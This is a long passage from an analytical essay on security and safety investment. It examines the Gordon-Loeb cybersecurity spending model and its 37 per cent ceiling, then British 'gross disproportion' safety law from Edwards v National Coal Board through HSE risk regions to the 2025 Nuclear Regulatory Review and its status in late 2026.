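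The difference can be large. The class I firm in the previous section expected to lose $200,000 and did best to spend $41,421. If it faces the same expected loss every year, with interest at 5 per cent and depreciation at 20 per cent, then under Krutilla and colleagues' formula it should build up about $183,000 of security assets, or 91 per cent of a year's expected loss. Maintaining them then costs about $37,000 a year, or 18 per cent. A manager who applied the 37 per cent ceiling to the initial purchase would reject it, although the annual upkeep is well below the ceiling.

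Callegaro and colleagues add bursts of attacks to the model. In their main example, the underlying rate is 27 attacks a year. Each attack raises the rate by 9, and the increase fades over the following weeks, so the firm faces about 60 attacks a year on average. Without new investment, 65 per cent of them succeed, at an average cost of $10,000 each. Security depreciates at 20 per cent a year, and the firm can raise its spending whenever attacks start to cluster. The best policy cuts the expected loss for the year from about $395,000 to $142,000.

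For a firm that starts with almost no extra security, this policy gives a net benefit 15 per cent higher than the best constant rate of spending. For a firm that is already well protected, the advantage is only 2.6 per cent. Much of the gain comes from varying spending over the year, not from reacting to bursts. When Callegaro and colleagues compared the policy with a plan that ignored bursts but used the correct average number of attacks, the gain was at most 0.6 per cent. Against a plan that assumed only 27 attacks a year, it was between 7.6 and 11.4 per cent for a firm starting with no extra security. On these numbers, a firm would gain far more from estimating the average correctly than from modelling the bursts. The results concern when to spend and do not themselves refute the ceiling.

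New technology can also change the curve. Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, allow the curve to jump when a much better defence appears, such as software that detects unusual behaviour on a network. They argue that the best level of spending would then fall, because the firm can get the same protection for less. But for the same class I firm in its original single-period setting, doubling the productivity of security raises the best level of spending from $41,421 to $50,000. It drops below the starting point only after a much larger improvement, and is about $34,700 at ten times the original productivity.

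### Evidence on the real curve

Whether the ceiling applies to a firm depends on the shape of S, on which there is very little evidence. Willemson saw no reason to assume that any function in Gordon and Loeb's two families matches a real case, and called for research into functions that do. According to Krutilla and colleagues, Farrow and Szanton still regarded the shape as an empirical question in a review a decade later, with many candidates that could justify spending above 37 per cent.

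Later applications have mostly borrowed a function instead of measuring one. Callegaro and colleagues use a class I function in which the first $10,000 of security halves the chance that an attack succeeds. They chose its parameters to be consistent with an earlier calibration, which used synthetic data. They therefore assume, rather than show, that security works as the function describes.

*Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics* (Carfora and Orlando, 2024) uses a public record of American data breaches from 2010 to 2019 to estimate how often businesses suffer breaches and how many records they lose. The record covers only breaches that became public and contains no financial losses, so Carfora and Orlando estimate those from the number of records exposed. The data help to estimate the expected loss but do not show how much a dollar of security reduces it, and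 for that they too assume a class I function. They conclude that maximising expected net benefit is not enough for a sound decision, and that firms should also look at how large their losses could be in a bad year.

The study of Japanese local governments by Tanaka and colleagues has a similar limitation. It found correlations between vulnerability and security spending, which can show how organisations behave but not whether they spend the right amount. To trace S itself, researchers would need to observe similar organisations that spend different amounts, and to know how often attackers try to get into each.

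### A guide to reasoning

In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou acknowledge that Willemson and Hausken found cases outside Lelarge's conditions in which the 37 per cent rule fails. They defend the model mainly as a framework for thinking, and reduce it to four steps, none of which uses the 37 per cent figure. A firm first estimates the value of each of its information sets, and then how likely each one is to be breached. Third, it combines these estimates in a grid of expected losses. Finally, it adds protection to each set for as long as the next investment saves at least what it costs.

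This is a good defence of the method but a weaker defence of the ceiling. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou expect diminishing returns because rational managers make the most productive investments first. That ordering cannot guarantee log-convexity. The firm with five servers cannot order its investments any better, and it should still spend 75 per cent of its expected loss. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou also observe that spending in their appliance-maker example stays below 37 per cent of expected loss for every information set. But every function in that example belongs to class I, for which Gordon and Loeb had already proved the ceiling.

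The fourth step also needs to change. Buying protection one piece at a time works when each piece helps on its own. But when the pieces work only together, or when a stronger defence could make an attacker give up, the first piece may look worthless even though the whole package would pay for itself. The firm then has to compare complete packages, including the option of buying nothing.

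## Gross disproportion in British safety law

The British rule for how much protection is enough comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a death in a coal mine, not from an economic model. Regulators attached numbers to it only decades later, and those numbers are still rules of thumb.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

A hidden defect caused part of the side of an underground roadway to fall, killing a colliery timberman. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a short case summary, more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports. The Coal Board's officials had never considered whether supporting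 this one was reasonably practicable, and the Board lost the case.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" implies a computation that weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The mine owner has a defence if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

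The Coal Board lost largely because it bore the burden of proof. An owner who has never weighed the risk against the cost has little to show a court, however expensive the supports might have been. The judges therefore did not have to settle what ratio of cost to risk would be gross. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what factors to consider in deciding this.

Asquith's wording suggests that the sacrifice must be far larger than the risk, since a risk worth a third of the sacrifice is hardly insignificant beside it. But the court also held that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows, in a passage quoted by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). No other quoted passage comes as close to a sliding scale.

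The image of the two scales also doesn't make clear how to treat a measure that removes only part of the risk. HSE counts only the part that the measure removes, as the economic rule does. Later court rulings and the 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Review have challenged the extra weight the test gives to safety.

### From the judgment to three regions of risk

Parliament used the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" for the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main British statute on workplace safety. HSE treats the phrase as equivalent to ALARP and takes its meaning from *Edwards*. But the judgment does not address whether some risks are too high to accept whatever the cost of reducing them, or low enough for a regulator to leave alone.

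HSE answered these questions after the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. In it, HSE disagreed with the many experts who thought the subject too difficult for the public or feared that discussing it would stir up objections. HSE wrote that the final judgment belongs to the people who have to bear the risk, with the best technical advice available.

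The 1988 document set out three tests. A risk may be so great that society must refuse it altogether, or so small that no further precaution is necessary. Between the two, the duty-holder must reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this scheme from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general and gave these guideline limits for a person's yearly risk of death:

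| Region | Workers | Members of the public | HSE's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Rules out the activity unless the risk can come down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the limits | Between the limits | Expects every reasonably practicable reduction |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Does not usually press for more |

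A risk is "tolerable" here if people live with it for some benefit, such as a job or electricity, and trust that someone is controlling it properly. Unlike with an "acceptable" risk, they still expect the duty-holder to keep it under review and reduce it further where possible.

The top region exists because weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A very profitable activity could pass such a test even if it were extremely dangerous to a few people. HSE therefore protects everyone from risks above a set limit, whatever the activity's benefits, and weighs costs only for risks below it.

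In practice the upper limits rarely matter, because public concern about an activity usually becomes decisive first. Even mining and quarrying, one of the most dangerous British industries, had a death rate of about 1 in 14,600 workers in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. For a single major industrial site, HSE also proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. It based this on Canvey Island, where ministers had judged the risk from the industrial installations just tolerable after improvements.

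The regions do not change the legal duty, although diagrams of them can suggest otherwise. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, stresses this in its October 2025 guidance for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. A site can do everything reasonably practicable and still pose an unacceptable risk, while one whose risk is broadly acceptable can break the law by refusing a cheap improvement. ONR uses the regions mainly to decide where to direct its attention.

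### The factors in use

At the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested a disproportion factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. ONR credits these figures to John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, and still cites them, but leaves each case to judgment.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* comes closest to a full sliding scale. HID, the Hazardous Installations Directorate, was the part of HSE that dealt with sites such as chemical plants. Its inspectors used a factor of at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region and at least 1, possibly at least 2, near the broadly acceptable region. The directorate left the figure in between to professional judgment. Locke's factors for the public also rise with the risk, but they never fall below 2.

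To apply a factor, inspectors need a money value for safety. HSE's *value of preventing a fatality* was about £1 million in 2001, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. It is the value of a small reduction in risk for many people, not the price of a particular person's life. It means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 people would together pay £1 million for a change that prevents one death on average.

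Suppose a measure costs £300,000 a year and prevents one death every ten years on average. It costs £3 million per death prevented, three times HSE's 2001 value. The company would have to adopt it if the risk were close to the unacceptable region, because a factor of 3 is well below 10. An inspector could reasonably decide that the cost was grossly disproportionate if the risk were close to the broadly acceptable region.

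A larger risk already lowers a measure's ratio of cost to benefit, because the measure usually prevents more harm. The disproportion factor also rises with the risk. If the same £300,000 prevented a death every two years instead of every ten, the ratio would fall from 3 to 0.6, and the measure would pass without any factor. The rising factor matters for measures that cost more than the harm they prevent even where the risk is high.

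Some industry guidance uses a single factor instead of a scale. UKOPA recommends that pipeline operators use a factor of 10 unless they have already set their own. It also adjusts the value of preventing a fatality for inflation, to about £2.5 million. An operator following both recommendations could have to spend up to £25 million for each death it expects to prevent, whereas Locke's factor for low public risks would set the limit at £5 million. A single factor is easier to apply, but it removes the distinction HSE was trying to make between high and low risks.

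### What the calculation may include

HSE gives no formula for gross disproportion, and a cost-benefit analysis is never enough on its own. An analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering, and a company cannot use one to justify departing from established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. HSE has detailed rules about what belongs in any analysis a company submits.

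The company may count the cost of buying, installing and running the measure, training people to use it, and production lost in a shutdown needed only to install it. It may not count the cost of deluxe features that safety does not require. Production that is only postponed does not count as lost. The 2004 draft checklist from UKOPA gives the example of oil that stays in the ground while a platform is under repair. The company can still sell the oil later, so the main cost is the delay.

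Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant. HSE wants all duty-holders to face the same standard, so a poor company may not impose more risk than a rich one.

Savings to the company come off the cost. If a measure also prevents damage to the plant, for example, the company must subtract the expected saving before comparing cost with safety benefit. It may then refuse the measure only if

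(cost − the company's own savings) ÷ value of the harm to people avoided > d

Where a company counts these savings can decide the result. Suppose a measure costs £100,000, saves the company £40,000 in damage to its plant and prevents £10,000 of harm to people. If the company subtracts the savings from the cost, the net cost is £60,000, six times the safety benefit, so with a factor of 3 it may refuse the measure. If it instead adds the savings to the benefits, the ratio is £100,000 to £50,000, or 2, and it has to go ahead. The draft checklist allows companies to count the savings as benefits because the error favours safety.

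Under HSE's standard method, the factor multiplies only the harm to people. Each pound of the company's own losses counts as one pound, as in the Gordon-Loeb model.

HSE also discounts future costs at 3.5 per cent a year but future safety benefits at only about 1.5 per cent, because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. A £1,000 cost due in 25 years therefore counts as about £420 today, while a £1,000 safety benefit due at the same time counts as about £690. This favours measures with long-lasting benefits, even before any disproportion factor is applied.

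Finally, a company that wants to reject a measure should show that its conclusion still holds when the assumptions change. The draft checklist warns that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Suppose the disproportion factor is 10 and the analysis did not use the most pessimistic input. A cost of 20 times the benefit would not be a compelling reason to reject the measure, because the true ratio could easily be below 10. The cost would need to be more than 30 times the benefit.

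### A chemical plant that might explode

In its worked example, HSE considers how much a company should pay to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant with an expected life of 25 years. An explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of one is 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the life of the plant.

The 2004 draft multiplies the number of casualties by a money value for each, and then by the chance of an explosion over 25 years. The calculation leaves out inflation and discounting.

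| Harm | People | Value per person | Total if the plant explodes | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £25,000,000 | £6,250 |
| Serious injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £5,600,000 | £1,400 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £2,200,000 | £550 |
| All harm | 260 | – | £32,800,000 | £8,200 |

Eliminating the risk is therefore worth £8,200. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely even for an explosion this severe, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £82,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor. UKOPA's more recent value of £2.5 million per death would double the largest item, from £6,250 to £12,500, but would not change the scale of the answer.

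The ceiling of £82,000 is modest for preventing an accident that could kill 20 people. Spread over the life of the plant, it is £3,280 a year, not enough to pay one full-time guard. The ceiling is low because the explosion, which would do £32.8 million of harm, is so unlikely that the expected harm is small even when multiplied by 10. At the same factor, spending £1 million would be justified only if the explosion were about 12 times as likely, at roughly 1 in 8,200 a year.

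Preventing even an accident at the limit of what HSE would tolerate does not justify an enormous sum. If an accident would kill 50 people and had a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, preventing the expected deaths over 25 years would be worth £312,500 at the draft's values. Applying a gross disproportion factor of 10 raises the justified spending to about £3.1 million. If the accident were more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year, HSE would treat the risk as intolerable, and the company could no longer use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid reducing it.

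The probability estimate can matter as much as the disproportion factor. HID warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the chance of the chemical plant exploding were 1 in 10,000 a year, the ceiling would be £820,000, and if it were 1 in a million, the ceiling would be £8,200. A company could halve its ceiling by arguing for a disproportion factor of 5 instead of 10, but it could save far more by persuading the regulator that explosions are rarer.

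The example works only because the company can estimate the probability. For hazards whose probability can't be estimated, HSE's 2001 guidance recommends shifting attention to the consequences and, in the extreme case, assuming that the event will happen. That assumption would raise the benefit of preventing the explosion from £8,200 to the full £32.8 million. HSE gives no rule for how much uncertainty justifies this shift, although the choice could decide almost any case involving a rare catastrophe.

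### Reasons for the bias toward safety

HSE says its approach has a "transparent bias" in favour of health and safety, and the reason it states most directly is uncertainty. Its 2001 guidance links the bias to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is not a reason to delay protection. The less anyone knows about a hazard, the more stringent the measures should be, particularly if the harm would be irreversible or fall on future generations.

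A good statistical argument supports this. Suppose the engineers' best guess for the chemical plant is 1 in 100,000 a year, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average is about 1 in 20,000, five times the best guess, because the high figure adds far more than the low one takes away. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis should use the average, so a company that used the best guess would need a factor of about 5 just to correct its estimate.

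The argument is weaker if the company has already used pessimistic figures. HID's scale assumes "cautious best estimates", and HSE also asks for a sensitivity analysis, so the company may allow for the same uncertainty two or three times. But a disproportion factor also gives some protection against accidents that nobody foresaw, which a sensitivity analysis can't cover because it varies only the inputs that someone thought to include.

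Public aversion to certain kinds of accident is another reason. HSE observed in 1988 that people take a different view of hazards that they dread or do not understand, or that could cause great harm from which they could not escape. It was explaining public attitudes to risk there, not justifying a particular factor. In HSE's later guidance, HID gives more weight to accidents such as a major explosion in a built-up area, and the draft checklist explains the high factor for the chemical plant by the severity of the consequences. The example values each of the 20 deaths no more highly than a single death elsewhere, so only the factor can account for aversion to a large accident.

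HSE sometimes allows for aversion in the money values instead. In 2001 it doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid one. If a disproportion factor of 10 is then applied, a company might have to spend up to 20 times the ordinary value of preventing a fatality to prevent one cancer death. That is hard to defend if the factor is also meant to reflect dread of cancer, because the dread is then counted twice.

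Strong public concern can also lead to new rules without any such calculation. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for providers of adventure activities, although deaths had been rare. Public consultation had shown that people expected a very high standard of care from these providers.

The remaining reason is that the party who pays for safety is often not the party at risk. HSE pointed out in 1988 that a dam endangers the people living near it while others further away share the benefits. It used the example to explain why society has to regulate such risks rather than leave them to individual choice. Economists make a related case for safety regulation in general. Radov, Spackman and Koenig, consultants at NERA, argue in *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (2016) that the deaths and injuries a company causes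 may cost it far less than the value society places on that harm, so the company would spend too little on safety if left to itself.

This is a strong argument for making the company count harm to other people, but it does not by itself justify counting that harm several times. If the chemical company had to treat the full £8,200 as its own loss, it would have the right incentive with a factor of 1. A higher factor could still help if the company understates the risk or exaggerates the cost, which it has a financial reason to do. HSE tells its inspectors to look for both. The factor would then compensate for biased figures, and a regulator who could check the figures independently would need the factor less.

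## The 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Review and the case against gross disproportion

In November 2025 a taskforce set up by the British government recommended abolishing the gross disproportion test. John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading, led the taskforce. The government had asked him how to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world for such projects and treats regulation as a central cause.

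The taskforce did not look at nuclear security, and only a few of its 47 recommendations concern how to weigh risk against cost. But one of those few would change the meaning of the Health and Safety at Work Act, which covers far more than nuclear sites.

### ALARP as a ratchet

Fingleton thinks ALARP can work well, but he complains that companies and inspectors have concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable". The rule then requires ever lower risks, even when the benefit is negligible.

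His main example is a radiation target. HSE treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. Regulators assume that every millisievert (mSv) of radiation adds about 0.005 per cent to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer, however small the dose. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.02 mSv a year, which is ONR's objective for people outside a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

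ONR describes the objective as the point beyond which its inspectors need not look further. According to Fingleton, companies and inspectors treat it as a target. The regulator also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its risk estimates had not changed significantly.

The comparison with natural radiation doesn't prove that the target is too strict, because the dose a company adds is a choice, unlike the background dose. The 2006 change is better evidence of a ratchet, because the regulator responded to the industry's dose reductions by expecting lower doses.

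Good practice can become stricter in the same way, when inspectors treat the safeguards of the latest plant as the starting point for the next. Companies may object that a safeguard costs too much, but few do. Fingleton found that nuclear companies calculate risks in detail but rarely compare them with the costs of safeguards. Many add the safeguard because they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more. One exception was the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

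Radov and colleagues had found much the same in their 2016 study, which ONR commissioned. ONR staff told them that a safety regulator should not normally need to know what a measure costs, because the company can object if the cost is excessive. But a company that knows its objection will count only if the cost is grossly disproportionate has to feel very strongly before it objects. In all their interviews, the consultants found only one use of a numerical disproportion factor, which was 10.

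ONR accepts part of this criticism. In *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, Grant (2025) agrees that companies don't often challenge ONR's decisions, and cites an independent review that found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion inside the regulator. Elsewhere, ONR says it knows of cases in which industry's or regulators' interpretation of the legal duty led to disproportionate outcomes.

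### Two disputes over one reactor

Fingleton's two case studies both concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design that Hitachi-GE submitted to ONR for approval.

The first dispute was about lifting. The reactor stores its spent fuel in a pool on the operating deck, as is standard for this type. Some inspectors objected because they regarded Sizewell B's 30-centimetre limit on lifting loads as good practice, although Sizewell B is a fundamentally different design. The alternatives discussed included a second lifting system, a major redesign of the building, and a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long and would in effect have meant redesigning the whole site. Some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken significant time and money.

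In the second case, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area. Fingleton calls the change expensive and puts the resulting dose reduction at one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, so the filters would spare a neighbour about 0.0001 mSv a year. On the regulators' assumption about radiation, this lowers the person's risk of a fatal cancer by 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure. At UKOPA's value of £2.5 million for preventing a death, the reduction is worth just over a penny per person per year. If 10,000 neighbours each got the full benefit, the filters would be worth roughly £125 a year. A disproportion factor of 10 raises this to £1,250, and doubling the value for cancer, as HSE did in 2001, raises it to £2,500.

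Even with the highest customary factor, the gross disproportion test would almost certainly have let Hitachi-GE refuse the filters. Fingleton describes the alternatives in the lifting dispute as "grossly disproportionate", so existing law already supported the company's position. Both cases are good evidence that people in the industry fail to apply the test, but they do little to show that it demands too much when applied.

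Readers also have to take the details on trust, because Fingleton gives no costs for either case and does not cite the supporting evidence, partly to let people speak openly. Campaign groups in the ONR-NGO Forum (2025) had already complained at the interim stage that the taskforce claimed to have evidence for its views but had presented none.

### What the judges said

Fingleton's legal argument is that the courts have never agreed on gross disproportion. The phrase comes from Lord Justice Asquith's judgment in *Edwards*, a Court of Appeal case. Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered what "reasonably practicable" means. In the summary printed at the head of its judgment, the test is only whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions are "disproportionate to the risk involved". Radov and colleagues quote two legal commentators,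 Elliott and Appleby, who point out that none of the judges in *Marshall* used the phrase "gross disproportion", although two of them referred to Asquith's judgment.

The Supreme Court returned to the question in 2011, in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. A worker had lost hearing at noise levels that complied with the British Standard of the time. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had said that an employer could leave out a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between its burdens and its benefits. Lord Mance rejected this as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute required only that the employer do all that was reasonably practicable.

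Fingleton presents this as a remark about gross disproportion, as does Nail (2025) in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, the law firm Burges Salmon's explanation of the recommendation that followed. Strictly, Lord Mance was rejecting the milder phrase "substantial disproportion". That makes his remark more damaging to the test, because a judge who thinks substantial disproportion is too much to require would hardly require gross disproportion.

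It is less clear whether the remark binds other courts. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's reasoning on the points that decided a case, and Radov and colleagues observe that gross disproportion was not a significant issue in this one. The judges also did not all agree about it. The court found for the employers by three votes to two, and Lord Kerr, in the minority, said an employer must show a gross disproportion. Lord Dyson did not quote Asquith's words, but quoted a different passage from *Edwards*, about cost counting for less as the risk grows. The other two judges expressed no view.

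The remark is therefore probably not binding, but Fingleton reports that lawyers are divided. Later in 2011, the Court of Appeal considered two criminal convictions under the 1974 Act. It cited *Baker* and said that what is reasonably practicable depends on all the circumstances, including the degree of foreseeable risk, the gravity of the possible injury and the implications of the suggested precautions. It did not choose between the two tests. HSE's lawyers advised that Asquith's wording remained the key precedent.

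An employer in doubt has reason to assume the stricter version, because guessing wrong can lead to a conviction. The uncertainty therefore adds to the caution that Fingleton complains about, whichever side is right about the law.

### Recommendation 8

Fingleton would end the dispute with secondary legislation. The question would no longer be whether a measure is grossly disproportionate, only whether it is proportionate to the risk. His Recommendation 8 lists six factors for deciding this:

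- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant guidance from ministers or the regulator
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, or restrict it

Nail describes this test as "substantively identical" to one that Burges Salmon had proposed to the taskforce, and expects it to matter well beyond the nuclear industry.

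A duty-holder already has to weigh the first four factors. The fifth would let ministers make the rule stricter or looser by issuing new guidance. The sixth is the biggest change, because the current test compares the cost of a measure with the risk it removes and does not explicitly count the wider value of the activity.

That value can be large. Fingleton estimates that one of the two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C, in Somerset, could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. If a new safeguard delayed the reactor by a year, the lost benefit could count against the safeguard. The same reasoning could favour a valuable but very dangerous activity, so HSE's upper limits on risk would matter more under Recommendation 8 than they do now.

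The list contains no weights and no maximum ratio of cost to benefit. A court could still find it proportionate to spend £2 to prevent £1 of expected harm if an accident might kill hundreds of people. Recommendation 8 would therefore make it easier to refuse a measure without turning ALARP into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Lives that the money could save elsewhere

The economists' main objection is that spending past the break-even point wastes money that could do more good elsewhere. On UKOPA's figures, a company may have to spend £25 million to prevent one expected death. If another programme can prevent a death for £2.5 million, the same £25 million would prevent ten deaths there.

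Radov and colleagues make this argument most strongly for publicly funded work. Even a disproportion factor of 2, for a risk that is extremely low and well understood, would not be considered good practice in other public services. Most of Britain's older nuclear sites are being decommissioned, and a single public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, pays for them from a fixed budget, so overspending on one hazard leaves less for the others.

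The objection is weaker when a private company pays. If a chemical firm avoids spending £25 million on safety, its owners and customers keep the money, and they may not spend any of it on saving lives. An economist would still call the spending inefficient, because the people it protects would value the extra safety at only £2.5 million, but those people would not receive the £25 million if the firm didn't spend it.

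When HSE regulated the railways, a public inquiry recommended a very costly system to stop trains passing red signals. HSE itself helped make the case against it and approved a much cheaper system that reduced the risk slightly less, which the railways adopted. Radov and colleagues report that gross disproportion never came up in the analysis.

### Counting caution twice

A related objection is that other parts of the calculation already favour safety, so adding a disproportion factor counts the same caution twice. Andrew Evans, a transport safety expert quoted by Radov and colleagues, traces the problem to the value placed on a life. After *Edwards*, the dead miner's widow received £984 in compensation, equivalent to about £27,000 in 2009. By then the official value of preventing a death was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much.

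Evans supposes that the judges in 1949 had something like the compensation figure in mind. If so, gross disproportion made sense then as a correction for a very low valuation of life. Ten times £27,000 is £270,000, and an employer who spends up to the 2009 value already pays about six times that. Multiplying the modern value by 10 as well would correct for an undervaluation that no longer exists.

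The argument is ingenious, but it depends on a guess about what the judges were thinking. Radov and colleagues concede that nobody knows what baseline Asquith had in mind, if any. He may have meant that employers should give safety much more weight than money, whatever monetary value is placed on a life.

The risk estimate may also be cautious already. In the nuclear industry, this is partly because estimates assume that every dose of radiation does harm. Some critics believe this assumption overstates the danger of low doses, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which sets the principles that most countries follow, warns against adding up very small doses to predict numbers of deaths. Regulators have good reason to keep the assumption, since there is no agreed replacement. But a company that uses it and then applies a factor to cover scientific uncertainty may be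 allowing for the same uncertainty twice.

A factor is also a clumsy way to allow for harms that have no price. A serious nuclear accident could change national energy policy or destroy public confidence in every reactor in the country. Such effects don't rise in step with the number of casualties. A near miss that hurt nobody could do great political damage, but the factor would add nothing to the calculation because it multiplies only the harm to people. Radov and colleagues would rather see such effects listed alongside the calculation and weighed openly.

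### Replies from defenders of the test

The fullest official defence of gross disproportion dates from 2006, when a House of Lords committee asked the government to define the term more clearly or replace it. The government replied that people value protection differently depending on the kind of risk and how they are exposed to it. Gross disproportion can account for those differences, which a fixed price per life does not. The government added that the British framework had stood the test of time and was envied and imitated around the world.

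Radov and colleagues agree with much of this but know of no other country that copies the gross disproportion test itself. Fingleton likewise calls Britain an outlier. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule generally requires a cost-benefit analysis before the regulator can impose changes on an existing plant. The British test isn't wrong just because it is unusual, and Fingleton acknowledges that the British nuclear industry has an excellent safety record. But that record can't show how much the test contributed to it, or whether a cheaper rule would have worked as well.

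The railway regulator instead argued in 2008 that Parliament would have chosen other words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. Radov and colleagues find this hard to take seriously because they see no satisfactory alternative wording that Parliament could have used. *Marshall v Gotham* also weakens the argument, since two readings of "reasonably practicable" were available to Parliament by 1974.

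The European Commission had challenged Britain for letting employers take cost into account at all, and lost. The ruling relied on gross disproportion, so some officials also worried that abandoning the phrase might expose Britain to another challenge. This is presumably a much smaller concern now that Britain has left the European Union.

The best defence of moderate factors comes from Radov and colleagues themselves. Because estimates of nuclear risk are so uncertain, they think a factor of 2 may be appropriate, though they doubt that anyone would call it "grossly" disproportionate. They also find it reasonable to demand more as a risk approaches the intolerable limit, because the alternative is a sudden jump from weighing costs to ignoring them. They object mainly to the language. In the great majority of cases nobody calculates anything, and an inspector who has learned that spending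 should be disproportionate will probably ask for too much.

They expected that asking for "proportionate" spending would usually lead to much the same decisions. If they are right, Fingleton's reform would save less than its supporters hope and endanger fewer people than its opponents fear. Unlike Fingleton, they also thought HSE and ONR were justified in resisting a more precise legal definition, because circumstances vary too much.

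### The reform by December 2026

The government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations at the November 2025 Budget and published its detailed response on 13 March 2026. Minhinick, also of Burges Salmon, points out that accepting the principle did not commit the government to every proposal as written.

In response to Recommendation 8, ministers promise in the main text of the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, which could leave the test in place with a clearer meaning. In an annex, they promise to clarify the legal definition of proportionality, "having regard to" Fingleton's suggestions, which sounds closer to replacing the test. The main text also mentions helping employers in the nuclear industry, but Fingleton's version would change the meaning of an Act that covers other industries too.

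Ministers also promised that no option would reduce the protection of workers or the public, which limits what the reform can do. Relaxing the gross disproportion test can save money without any loss of safety where companies now buy safeguards that achieve almost nothing, like the reactor filters. But a measure that costs three times the harm it prevents still prevents some harm, so people would be slightly less safe if the reform let a company skip it.

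The government planned to consult on the change by summer 2026 and finish it by the end of the year. It does not appear to have opened the consultation or made any regulations by early December 2026, so employers still face the old test and the doubts about it.

An expert panel was also due to report by June on how the nuclear industry should interpret "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" risk. Wangmo (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, that some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days overdue. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

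Britain had also changed its Prime Minister and Chancellor since the March response. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) nevertheless gave the end of 2027 as the deadline for the whole programme, and *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) gave the same deadline two months later.

ONR has moved faster on the parts it controls. It issued a policy reminding inspectors that good practice is a regulatory concept that no law prescribes. It also consulted over the summer on new Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance that contains its dose targets. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026), ONR expected to publish the final version in December. These changes may matter more in practice than a new definition of proportionality, because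 both of Fingleton's case studies depend on how inspectors and companies behave.

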